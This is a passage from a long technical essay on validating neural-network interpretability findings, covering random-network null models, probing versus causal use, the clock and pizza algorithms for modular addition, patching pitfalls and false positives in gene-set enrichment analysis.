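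$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The symbol # stands for the number of randomized networks that score at least as high as the trained one.

With *B* = 20, there are 21 networks in all. If the trained network were no different from the others in this respect, it would score highest by luck about once in 21 tries. If no random network reaches its score, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. If one does, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095, and the finding fails. Twenty runs are enough for a valid test, but the trained network has to score higher than every random one to pass. With 100 runs, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099, and the finding still passes if up to four random networks reach the trained network's score.

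The formula uses only the ranking of the scores, not the size of the gap between them. Simon and Zou ran one shuffled network, so *B* was 1 and the p-value couldn't be lower than 0.5. Even so, a gap of thousands of matches to none is hard to explain except by training. The p-value mostly helps when the scores are close, and a paper should report both the p-value and the size of the gap.

Beating the null model also validates only the set of features as a whole, not each match. Suppose a trained network has 2,500 matching features and 20 random networks have about 500 each. The trained network passes easily, but perhaps a fifth of its matches are of a kind random weights also produce, and the test doesn't identify which ones.

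### What the test did to probing results

Méloux and colleagues began with a demonstration similar to the salmon study. They gave BERT, a language model from 2018, random weights and fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. They acknowledge that the correlations are an easy case, since a standard correction should remove them. The harder cases are results that are far above chance but little better than those from a random network.

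They then ran the full test, with *B* = 100, on three probing tasks. For sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences and a linear probe on each layer of the trained BERT. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks, although the later layers were beginning to do better. The random networks probably did well because the average activation over a sentence keeps a rough record of its words, and words like "awful" are a good clue to sentiment.

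For parts of speech, only the middle layers still significantly outperformed the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they had outperformed a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack information about grammar. Much of that information is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network looks up for each word, and remains after passing through random layers, so the relevant measure is how much the trained layers add.

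Their last task reproduced an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had found that probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Méloux and colleagues kept the embeddings and randomized everything after them, which lowered the figure to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers kept it somewhat higher, and by the end the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. So the finding survives, but a good part of the map was in the lookup table all along. (The embeddings come from training as well, so the network did learn where places are.)

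The sentiment result needs more care than the other two, because failing to beat a random network doesn't prove that training added nothing. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate on parts of speech, and a probe on an untrained version was 96.3% accurate. But selectivity was 31.4 points for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, which suggests that the second probe relied more on recognising individual words. Because two networks can get the same score in different ways, a tie with a null model removes a piece of evidence for the finding but isn't strong evidence against it.

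### Which errors a null model can catch

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an explanation can go wrong, and a null model helps with only some of them.

*Estimation error* means that the result depends on the random seed, the sample or the settings, or that the researchers ran many tests without correcting for them. The salmon result is an example. Ordinary statistical practice deals with this kind of error, and rerunning the whole method on random networks deals with part of it. If the method finds matches by trying millions of combinations, it tries just as many on the random networks. But this rerun doesn't show whether another SAE, trained with a different seed, would find the same features.

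Researchers sometimes measure something other than what they claim, as when they show that a probe can read a concept from the activations and then report that the network computes it. Null models catch many of these errors, such as citing a glycine feature as evidence of what training taught ESM-2. But random weights can't show whether a trained network uses the information it has. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Null models can be useful there too. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of language models' explanations of their own answers, ran the same intervention with two kinds of null direction to detect any effect of the procedure itself.

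*Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, a circuit might account for 30% of a network's behaviour when circuits from random networks account for 5% of theirs. The circuit beats the null model but leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. The remedy is to report how much error remains.

The last failure is *non-identifiability*, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider this the deepest problem, and a null model does little to solve it, since two rival circuits can both beat every random network. They describe getting rid of dead salmons as a low bar. On their view, a match must beat a suitable null model to count, but even then it may be wrong.

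### Objections and replies

Méloux and colleagues answer the objection that the failures may be specific to particular methods, and that better methods will fix them without any new statistics. They reply that many of the fixes so far have been statistical, such as limiting the capacity of probes, checking SAEs on held-out data or adding random baselines, and that researchers have introduced them case by case. This seems right. People could stop using guided backpropagation for tasks it fails at, but they learned about the failure by running it on random weights. Someone who claims to have a better method has to show that it's better, and a null model is one of the easier ways to do that.

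A realist about mechanisms holds that a network implements one particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. Méloux and colleagues don't reject this view, but they point out that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, and so has even more reason to care whether other algorithms fit equally well. This is a good reply, but it supports their demand for identifiability more than their demand for null models.

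Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps with a concrete task. Proponents of null models reply that benchmarks of usefulness can also produce spurious findings, or "dead salmons", if nobody runs a null model or reports the uncertainty. If a linear model built on SAE features predicts where proteins end up in the cell, a biologist who only wants the predictions can use it, whatever explains its success. But if features from a random network predicted just as well, that success wouldn't show that the SAE had found anything the trained network learned.

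The compute required is a more practical worry. Méloux and colleagues say that the tests needn't take much, since nobody has to retrain the network and several kinds of null model need at most one extra pass of the data through it. Twenty random versions are enough. This is convincing for probes, which take little compute to train, but less so for SAEs. Simon and Zou trained 120 SAEs to choose one per layer. Repeating that on 20 random networks would take 2,400 more, and that is for ESM-2's smallest version, which is tiny by current standards. A researcher with a large model might reasonably use a few random networks and a simpler selection step, and rely on the size of the gap between the real and random networks instead of the p-value.

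Finally, Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Much of the biology work is exploratory. Adams and colleagues, for example, offered their alanine feature as something to look into, and it would be unreasonable to require a comparison with 20 random networks first. But the exemption doesn't cover the positive-control argument, because someone who cites a rediscovery as a reason to trust the method is making a claim about how it performs.

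## The view that a match shows what is encoded, not what is computed

A feature can match a known label, disappear when researchers scramble the weights, and still have no effect on the network's output. The activations at any layer contain more information than later layers use, and a feature may capture some of the unused information. Researchers who hold this view accept a match as evidence of what the activations contain, but not of the mechanism that produces the output.

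### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's decision. They took both terms from earlier work, but complained that researchers kept conflating them.

They illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that supposedly highlights the words a model based its answer on. The system highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People do better at their task with the system because they can use the sensible-looking highlights to judge when to trust the answer. But the highlights are chosen at random, so they don't reflect how the model works.

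Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness shouldn't involve human judgement of the explanation, since anyone able to judge it would already understand the model. They also rule out labels supplied by people, because these describe what a model *should* do, and an explanation needs to be just as accurate when the model is wrong.

Swiss-Prot, a curated reference, is a large collection of such labels. Suppose a protein model predicts a binding site in the wrong place because it relies on a quirk of its training data. An explanation based on the quirk would be faithful but match nothing in Swiss-Prot, while an unfaithful explanation based on a well-known binding motif would match. Ranking the two by agreement with Swiss-Prot would put the unfaithful one first.

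This argument is strongest against claims about how a network makes decisions. A high F1 score is direct evidence that a layer contains a direction for zinc fingers, but not that the network uses that direction to predict anything. For claims about what the network uses, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires a check that could refute the explanation, such as comparing the explanation's predictions with what the model does when someone changes its activations.

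### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

Research on probes shows that networks can hold information without using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested whether a probe could read the tense of a sentence's main verb from the networks' activations. They trained some of the networks only on the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it couldn't help with the task. A probe still read tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on equally many ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing.

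Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. With random starting embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63% for both networks, which is still above chance. Probes also detected noise in an artificial task that required only comparing the first letters of two strings. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* into half the strings at random, and probes detected it well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Perhaps training does little to remove irrelevant information when a network has spare capacity.

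An SAE feature for tense in the past-only network could match a linguist's labels very well without revealing anything about how the network judges whether one sentence follows from another. To test whether a network uses a property, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed erasing it from the activations and checking whether the predictions change. It found that high probe accuracy did not mean that the network used the property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise recommends removing or changing the encoded information to find out whether later computation depends on it.

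Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether models use the information that probes can decode from them, on a task with a known textbook algorithm. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). The textbook algorithm uses a stack, a list of the open brackets from which the program always closes the latest one first. Probes could read the number of open brackets from the activations (correlation 0.67) and, less well, the distance between brackets in the nesting (0.35). But erasing the eight directions most closely tied to the distance probe lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, while erasing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5 points.

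The network relied on attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from other positions. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4.

The network may still use distance. Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the final block, where the search for the right bracket may already be over. When they also removed the corresponding directions from the vectors that determine where attention goes, the share of attention on the right bracket fell by 0.78, on a scale from 0 to 1. The information probably helps the network find the bracket and then remains in the activations, so whether it counts as used depends on where in the network someone looks.

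Probes can miss information that a model uses, as well as find information it doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both mismatches in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but swapping those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues split a probe for true and false statements into SAE features and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

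### The giraffe feature

An SAE could find a concept that later layers never treat as a unit. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, made this point in an online discussion by imagining a network that draws animals on request. The first thirty layers work out what the user wants and summarise it in fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw whatever those numbers specify. Bushnaq guessed that an SAE trained on the second half would find features for "giraffe" and "elephant" and, with a larger dictionary, "fat giraffe".

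The SAE's training favours animal features over attribute features because it keeps most features inactive. Every animal has some value for most of the fifty attributes, so describing an activation by attributes takes up to fifty active features, while describing it by animal takes one. But the second half of the network contains only geometry. If someone set the fifty attribute values to describe a unicorn, that half would draw one, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

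A giraffe feature would do well on the usual tests. It would match the label "giraffe" almost perfectly. It would probably vanish if researchers scrambled the weights, because only a trained first half of the network turns the word into the right fifty numbers. An intervention would also seem to confirm it, since setting the activations to their giraffe values would make the network draw a giraffe. To find the real variables, someone would have to think of increasing the tail-length variable alone and checking that this lengthens the tail of any animal the network draws.

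One reply in the discussion was that language models are different because they do a huge number of tasks, while the example has only one. A dictionary with a separate entry for every animal would have less room for Latin grammar or computer code, so an SAE might learn the fifty attributes instead.

Bushnaq later described a harder case, in which a language model stores some facts under particular animals and others under attributes. The thousand animal directions and the fifty attribute directions fill the same fifty-dimensional space, and either set alone can reproduce the activations. Adding the two reconstructions would give twice the actual activations, so no dictionary can have all 1,050 quantities as its feature strengths. Some readers objected that if "elephant" is only a bundle of attributes, the model has no separate concept of an elephant. Whether or not they are right, a zinc-finger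 feature could describe the proteins correctly and still be the wrong variable for explaining how ESM-2 fills in a hidden amino acid.

### The clock and the pizza

Arithmetic offers a better test than thought experiments because researchers can write down the competing algorithms exactly. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks reliably learn this method, using the same task with 59 "hours".

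In the clock algorithm, the number *a* becomes the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* is 2π/59 times a whole number. The network multiplies coordinates to get the angle of the sum, then gives each candidate answer *c* a score:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The score is highest when *c* is the right answer.

Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer with constant attention, which can't do this multiplication. It learned the task perfectly, and it too placed the numbers on a circle. But it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both come to 4, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 2. The numbers 6 and 10 also add to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite. All the midpoints for a given sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, like points in two opposite slices of a pizza.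 The network has to identify the line without regard to the side, which it can do with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. The result is:

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the midpoint is the centre, and the answer can't be recovered from it. The network makes up for this by combining several circles with different spacings. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

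Most of the obvious evidence fitted both algorithms. Both networks had nearly perfect circles and gave correct answers. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in its scores, while the pizza formula explained 99%. Someone who knew only the clock might well have accepted 75% as a good match with some noise.

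Two tests distinguished the algorithms. A network that uses only the average of two points should respond identically to a small shift in either one, while in the clock algorithm the effect of shifting one point depends on the position of the other. The similarity between the two responses was 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the ordinary one. The extra factor also implies that a pizza network's score for the correct answer depends on *a* − *b*. The constant-attention network showed this pattern clearly, but the ordinary one did not.

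On this reading, the two networks give the same answers by different methods. That contradicts what Jacovi and Goldberg found many tests of faithfulness assume, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The circle isn't universal either, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had circular embeddings.

Two papers from 2025 challenge this account. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same general algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, only one whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, and that number is 10. Similarly, each neuron in the networks responds to a group of answers that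 lie close together on a circle with a particular spacing, and several spacings together identify one answer.

The other paper examined the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at the inputs to groups of first-layer neurons. Write θ for the angle of a number on the circle. A typical neuron receives a wave for each number, and if both have the same offset φ, then:

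$$\cos(\theta_a+\varphi)+\cos(\theta_b+\varphi)=\cos\varphi\,(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)-\sin\varphi\,(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)$$

The two brackets on the right are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint, so every such neuron receives a mixture of the same two numbers. In the supposed clock network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and they formed the pizza disc. The neurons were also most active when *a* and *b* were close together, which is also supposed to be a sign of a pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

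This seriously challenges the clock interpretation, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain. The networks still respond differently to small shifts in their inputs, and the disc in the first layer doesn't by itself explain why. Like the shared circle, the shared disc is a resemblance in shape, and the circle turned out to be compatible with both algorithms. Part of the disagreement is about the level of description, since the networks look similar in their first-layer inputs but different in their output scores. The claim that a network implements the clock algorithm is hard to test until someone specifies the level at which it should hold.

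### Multiplying permutations

A similar dispute concerns permutations, or rearrangements of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and carrying out one after another is always equivalent to a single permutation, which the network has to predict when given the two. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) follows the set-up of earlier work on this task. The network trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and is tested on the other 8,640, where it can succeed only by learning the rule.

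Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks solve such tasks with representation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies operations by turning them into matrices. Each permutation *a* gets a matrix ρ(*a*), chosen so that ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). The network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and scores each candidate *c* by a trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal:

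$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

If *c* is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. The clock is a special case, because a rotation by an angle θ has a trace of 2 cos θ. One textbook theory therefore seemed to cover both tasks.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reverse-engineered networks trained to combine permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found circuits that break the problem up using cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of permutations. For example, the 120 permutations of five objects fall into five blocks of 24 according to where they send the first object. If *b* moves that object to place 3, and *a* moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, then applying *b* and then *a* moves it to place 5. That leaves 24 candidates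 for the combined permutation, and doing the same for three more objects leaves one.

The weights would match representation theory under either account. The answer to the yes-or-no question "does the first object go to place 5?" equals exactly a constant plus a weighted sum of entries from the four-by-four matrices of one of this group's textbook representations. A unit that detects the coset therefore looks, after the usual decomposition, much like a unit that holds part of ρ(*a*). The match is expected under both algorithms, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it provides little evidence for one over the other.

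The accounts differ in what should happen between input and output, so the hidden units are the place to look. If the network multiplies matrices, its hidden units have to jointly encode the product. If it uses cosets, units should respond according to the block that contains the answer. McCracken and colleagues think the coset circuits refute the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal, but they aren't quite neutral, because their own theory generalises cosets.

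Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to reconcile the two accounts and to verify the result with compact proofs. A compact proof uses an explanation of the weights to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than running the network on every input. If the explanation leaves out something important, the guarantee is weak or worthless, so this is a much harder test than checking whether the explanation resembles textbook mathematics. But even when the guarantee is strong, a different explanation might give an equally strong one.

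### Several circuits in one network

Sometimes a network's behaviour has two good explanations because the network contains two mechanisms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. In an earlier study (ICLR 2025), Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched toy networks and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks.

A network for "exclusive or", which should answer yes when exactly one of two inputs *A* and *B* is on, shows how this can happen. Suppose it has four hidden units, each equal to 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and answers yes if this total exceeds 0.25:

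$$\tfrac12\big[(A \text{ or } B)-(A \text{ and } B)\big]+\tfrac12\big[(A \text{ without } B)+(B \text{ without } A)\big]$$

Each half is a correct textbook formula for exclusive or. One researcher might extract the first pair of units, show that it gives the right answer for every input, and report a match. Another could do the same with the second pair. Deleting either pair alone leaves every answer correct, so a test of necessity would suggest that neither pair matters. But if both were deleted, the network could never answer yes.

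*Dead Salmons* distinguishes overdetermination from underspecification, in which many descriptions fit the same observations, as with the giraffe and its fifty attributes. Méloux and colleagues suggest reducing underspecification by restricting the kinds of explanation researchers may propose, and reducing overdetermination with richer and more targeted interventions.

### How causal tests mislead

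Interventions can also mislead. For example, when researchers delete a component, others may compensate, which is known as the hydra effect. The deleted component then looks unimportant even though it performed the computation in the intact model.

Another problem affects patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Researchers often copy only the part along one direction, hoping to change a single concept. Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed that this can activate a pathway the network wasn't using. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for plural sentences and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output, but is always 0 on ordinary inputs. A plural sentence gives (1, 0) and a singular one (−1, 0).

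We can now patch the plural run into the singular one along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The runs differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the singular activation becomes (0, 1). The output changes because the second number has changed from 0 to 1. But the second number normally carries no information about plurals. The first number carries that information and has no effect on the output, so the diagonal only appears to be a direction the network uses for plurals.

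Causal abstraction tests a stronger claim, that the network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers propose an algorithm, fit a map from its variables to parts of the activations, and check that swapping values in the network has the effects expected from the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues (2025) found that such methods can produce explanations even for random networks. A flexible enough map can compute the algorithm itself, much as Hewitt and Liang's more flexible probe memorised random tags.

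### What survives

Interventions remain the best way to test claims about use, especially when two explanations predict different results. The bracket experiment still supports a fairly strong claim. Blocking one link severely hurt performance and blocking a random one did not, which is difficult to explain unless the network needed that link. Sharma and colleagues also restored the correct activations at different stages of a run that had gone wrong. Restoring them after the second layer's attention fixed every answer, but this was bound to happen because everything downstream then received the correct activations. Restoring them before that step fixed almost nothing, which is the informative result. Even this claim applies only to particular networks, since one training run produced a similarly accurate network that did the lookup in the first layer.

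A match with known science is still evidence of what information the network encodes, which may be all a biologist needs to label new proteins. But predicting how the network will behave on an unusual protein, or after an edit to its activations, requires evidence of how the network uses that information.

That evidence will usually be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, since any explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out. They would rather know how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. By that standard, the clock formula was a partial explanation of the pizza network. It accounted for most of the variation in the scores but did not show that a single circle would fail on opposite numbers.

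## How often matches arise by chance: the record of enrichment analysis

Biologists were matching lists of genes against curated databases long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a biological model. Bora and colleagues estimate that about 10,000 articles a year now do this. Statisticians have run the same tests on meaningless lists, such as genes whose activity happens to follow a map of random numbers across the brain. Many of these lists matched something in the databases, often something plausible. Kendiukhov used the same kind of test on Geneformer's features, so the results from meaningless lists give a fair idea of how easily a worthless feature could match.

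### Genes that could never have made the list

Suppose a feature's 20 top genes include three from a pathway of 100 genes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. With all of them as the background, a random list of 20 would contain 0.1 pathway genes on average, and the Fisher test gives a small p-value:

$$p = 1-\sum_{i=0}^{2}\frac{\binom{100}{i}\binom{19900}{20-i}}{\binom{20000}{20}} \approx 0.00013$$

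But suppose the experiment detected only 2,000 genes, including all 100 in the pathway. The other 18,000 could never have made the list, whatever the feature responds to. A random list from the 2,000 would contain one pathway gene on average, so three is nothing special:

$$p = 1-\sum_{i=0}^{2}\frac{\binom{100}{i}\binom{1900}{20-i}}{\binom{2000}{20}} \approx 0.075$$

Shrinking the background doesn't always have this effect. If the experiment had detected only 10 of the pathway's genes, or one in ten, the same fraction as for genes generally, the p-value would be about 0.0001, much as before. The mistake is serious when an experiment is more likely to detect the pathway's genes than other genes, which is common because the genes active in a tissue are the ones that carry out its functions.

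Simillion, Liechti and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the pitfalls of gene set enrichment analysis with SetRank*, describe sample source bias, in which the matches reflect the tissue rather than the condition under study. In a dataset comparing brain tumours with healthy brain, they first used every gene on the measuring chip as the background, and four of the ten top-ranked terms were specific to the brain, including "synaptic vesicle transport". When they removed the genes that the tissue didn't seem to express, only one of the top ten was specific to the brain. Removing the same number of genes at random left four, so the smaller background alone didn't explain the improvement.

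Testing against the wrong background genes can produce many false matches. Bora and colleagues analysed leukaemia cells with and without the drug azacitidine. They found 207 significant Reactome pathways when the background was the genes detected in the experiment. Using all annotated genes instead added another 601, so about three quarters of the longer list was spurious, even though every pathway on it had passed an FDR threshold of 1%. In 100 simulations with the wrong background, some gene sets, including ones related to cancer, were false positives every time.

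For a single-cell model, the background should contain only genes that occurred in the cells, and often enough to enter the averages, rather than the model's whole vocabulary. Geneformer's input is a list of the genes a cell uses, so a gene that is silent throughout the dataset can't become a top gene for any feature. The genes that remain may be an unusual selection. Stokes, Cen and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research*, point out that single-cell methods capture only part of a cell's RNA, mostly from the more abundant genes, and that this affects the validity of any pathway analysis.

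A similar problem arises with protein models because the F1 score depends on which positions a researcher includes. If a label covers 1% of all positions but 40% of positions in the proteins that carry it, a feature that is active at every position scores 0.02 when the test includes all proteins and 0.57 when it includes only the labelled ones.

### Correcting for thousands of tests

The correction for multiple testing works well if the lists are random draws from the right background. In Bora and colleagues' simulations with random genes, it removed almost all the false matches. They estimate that without the correction, about 45% of the results in the leukaemia data could be false.

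Both errors are common in published work. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022) examined 235 analyses in 186 open-access articles from 2019. Of the 197 that tested a list of genes against a background, only eight described an appropriate background. About 43% of the analyses that ran a statistical test did not correct for multiple testing. Only 35 of the 235 had none of the major flaws surveyed. When Wijesooriya and colleagues extended the survey to 1,630 analyses, articles with more citations were no better.

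Some of this is poor reporting rather than poor statistics, because an analysis that used the right background without mentioning it counts as a failure. Wijesooriya and colleagues acknowledge that many of the articles came from lower-ranked journals. But they reanalysed seven gene-expression datasets and found that the choice of background changed the results a great deal. On average, only 44% of the pathways that were significant with either the right or the wrong background were significant with both.

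An interpretability study multiplies the tests again, because every feature has its own list. Suppose the researcher corrects separately for each feature at an FDR of 5%. If a list has no true enrichment, every significant result for it is false, so the procedure allows a 5% chance of getting at least one. In a dictionary of 4,608 worthless features, about 230 could then match something. If the researcher also corrects separately within each of five databases, and the databases are independent, the chance per feature rises to as much as 23%:

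$$1-(1-0.05)^5 \approx 0.23$$

Over 1,000 features could then match by chance. That would still be a much smaller share than the 52.4% Kendiukhov found for Geneformer, so the number of tests alone is unlikely to explain that figure.

### Genes that rise and fall together

Correcting for multiple testing assumes that the original p-values are valid. If the test relies on a false assumption about genes, its p-values are wrong, and the correction does not fix them.

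Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, separated two hypotheses that an enrichment test might be trying to reject. Imagine an experiment on a drug. Let π with subscript *G* be the share of genes in a set *G* that the drug truly affects, and let π with subscript *R* be the share among the rest. The *competitive* null hypothesis compares the set with other genes, while the *self-contained* null hypothesis considers the set alone:

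$$H_{\text{competitive}}:\ \pi_G \le \pi_R \qquad\qquad H_{\text{self-contained}}:\ \pi_G = 0$$

The self-contained hypothesis has a clear meaning but is often too easy to reject. Tumours differ from healthy tissue in so many genes that almost every pathway contains an affected one. The competitive hypothesis is harder to reject, and the Fisher test is designed to test it. But the test's p-value is calculated as if genes were sampled independently, and genes in the same pathway are not independent.

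The effect on the p-value comes from the spread of the count. If each of *m* genes in a set has a probability π of appearing affected by chance, and the results for any two genes have a correlation *r*, the variance of the number that appear affected is:

$$m\,\pi(1-\pi)\,\big[1+(m-1)\,r\big]$$

If 100 genes each have a 5% chance of being counted, the average count is 5. If the genes are independent, the standard deviation is about 2.2, so a count of 15 is 4.6 standard deviations above the average. If the correlation *r* between genes is only 0.1, the standard deviation is 7.2, and the same count is an unremarkable 1.4 standard deviations above the average. The Fisher test assumes independence in both cases, so a significant result may mean that the drug affects the pathway unusually often, or only that the pathway's genes are correlated.

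Goeman and Bühlmann simulated 20 subjects in two groups of ten, with 10,000 genes in sets of 100. No gene differed between the groups, so every significant set was a false positive. They varied how strongly the activity of genes in the same set was correlated and counted how often the test produced a false positive.

| Correlation within sets | Significant at p < 0.05 | Significant at p < 0.001 | Significant at p < 0.00001 |
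|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.058% | 0.0006% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.70% | 0.12% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.9% | 2.4% |

The last column shows why FDR correction doesn't help. The correction guards against false positives by requiring smaller p-values, but the smaller the p-value, the larger the factor by which it is wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, the test produces 2.4 times as many false positives as it should at a threshold of 0.05, but 2,400 times as many at 0.00001. If this held for all 2,825 Reactome pathways, an average of about 68 would fall below 0.00001 without any real effect and easily pass the correction.

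Goeman and Bühlmann recommended shuffling the subjects instead of the genes. The researcher reassigns the labels "treated" and "untreated" at random, repeats the analysis many times, and checks how often the gene set does as well as it did with the true labels. This preserves the correlation between genes, so the correlation no longer counts as evidence. Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2020), in *Gene Set Analysis*, describe a test of how much correlation matters. On data from the pancreas, a method that ignored correlation found 42% of gene sets significant, almost five times as many as GSEA, a popular program that can shuffle the subjects. After researchers scrambled the labels of several datasets, GSEA found almost no significant sets, as it should, while the other method still found many.

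Shuffling subject labels requires many subjects, so many studies shuffle genes instead. Shuffling the labels also changes the hypothesis being tested, because no gene truly differs between the shuffled groups.

Goeman and Bühlmann mention the same problem in searches for enriched terms in a cluster of genes with similar activity. A feature's top 20 genes are quite similar to such a cluster, since genes that a cell uses together appear together in the model's input. The Fisher test's p-value treats a repeat of the study as drawing new genes. An interpretability researcher would rather know what would happen with new cells or another network, and a test of that should keep the genes fixed.

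### Sets that share genes

One group of genes can also produce many matches, because gene sets overlap. Simillion and colleagues found that 18.2% of pairs of sets in Gene Ontology's biological processes share at least one gene, as do 11.8% of pairs in Reactome. Some sets lie entirely within others. A list containing eight genes for copying DNA may match "DNA replication", a larger set for the cell cycle and several smaller sets inside them, all because of those eight genes.

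The program SetRank drops a gene set if it is no longer significant once the genes it shares with another significant set are removed. On benchmark data, SetRank had a false-positive rate of 0.09%, compared with 0.5% for the best of the 16 other methods tested. But it was also much more likely to miss relevant gene sets. Each of the 42 datasets came with one disease gene set that a method ought to find, and SetRank ranked that set in only ten of them.

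Overlap between gene sets doesn't change the share of features that match at least one set, but it inflates claims about how much biology the features cover. A study that checks features against Gene Ontology, Reactome and KEGG may count the same group of cell-division genes many times. It could avoid this by reporting how many distinct groups of genes account for the matches.

### Natural selection in simulated flies

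Geneticists often look for genes that have recently helped a population adapt. A useful mutation that spreads quickly carries neighbouring DNA with it, which leaves a stretch of the chromosome with unusual patterns of variation. Researchers scan for such stretches, list the genes in them, and test the list for enrichment. If the list makes biological sense, they tend to trust the scan more.

Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*, tried this on 100 simulated datasets, each with 40 fruit fly X chromosomes, under neutral evolution, in which no mutation gives an advantage. The simulated population had gone through a severe crash, as European flies seem to have done. A standard program scored 10,000 points along the chromosome, and the genes at or near the top-scoring 0.5% of points became the candidates, an average of 43 per dataset.

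After correction, 77 of the 100 simulated datasets had at least one significant category. The average was 5.19 and the maximum was 25. The same analysis of real flies from North Carolina found nine significant categories, while 16 of the simulated datasets had more than ten. By the randomization formula that Méloux and colleagues use, the real result would therefore have a p-value of at least 17/101, or about 0.17.

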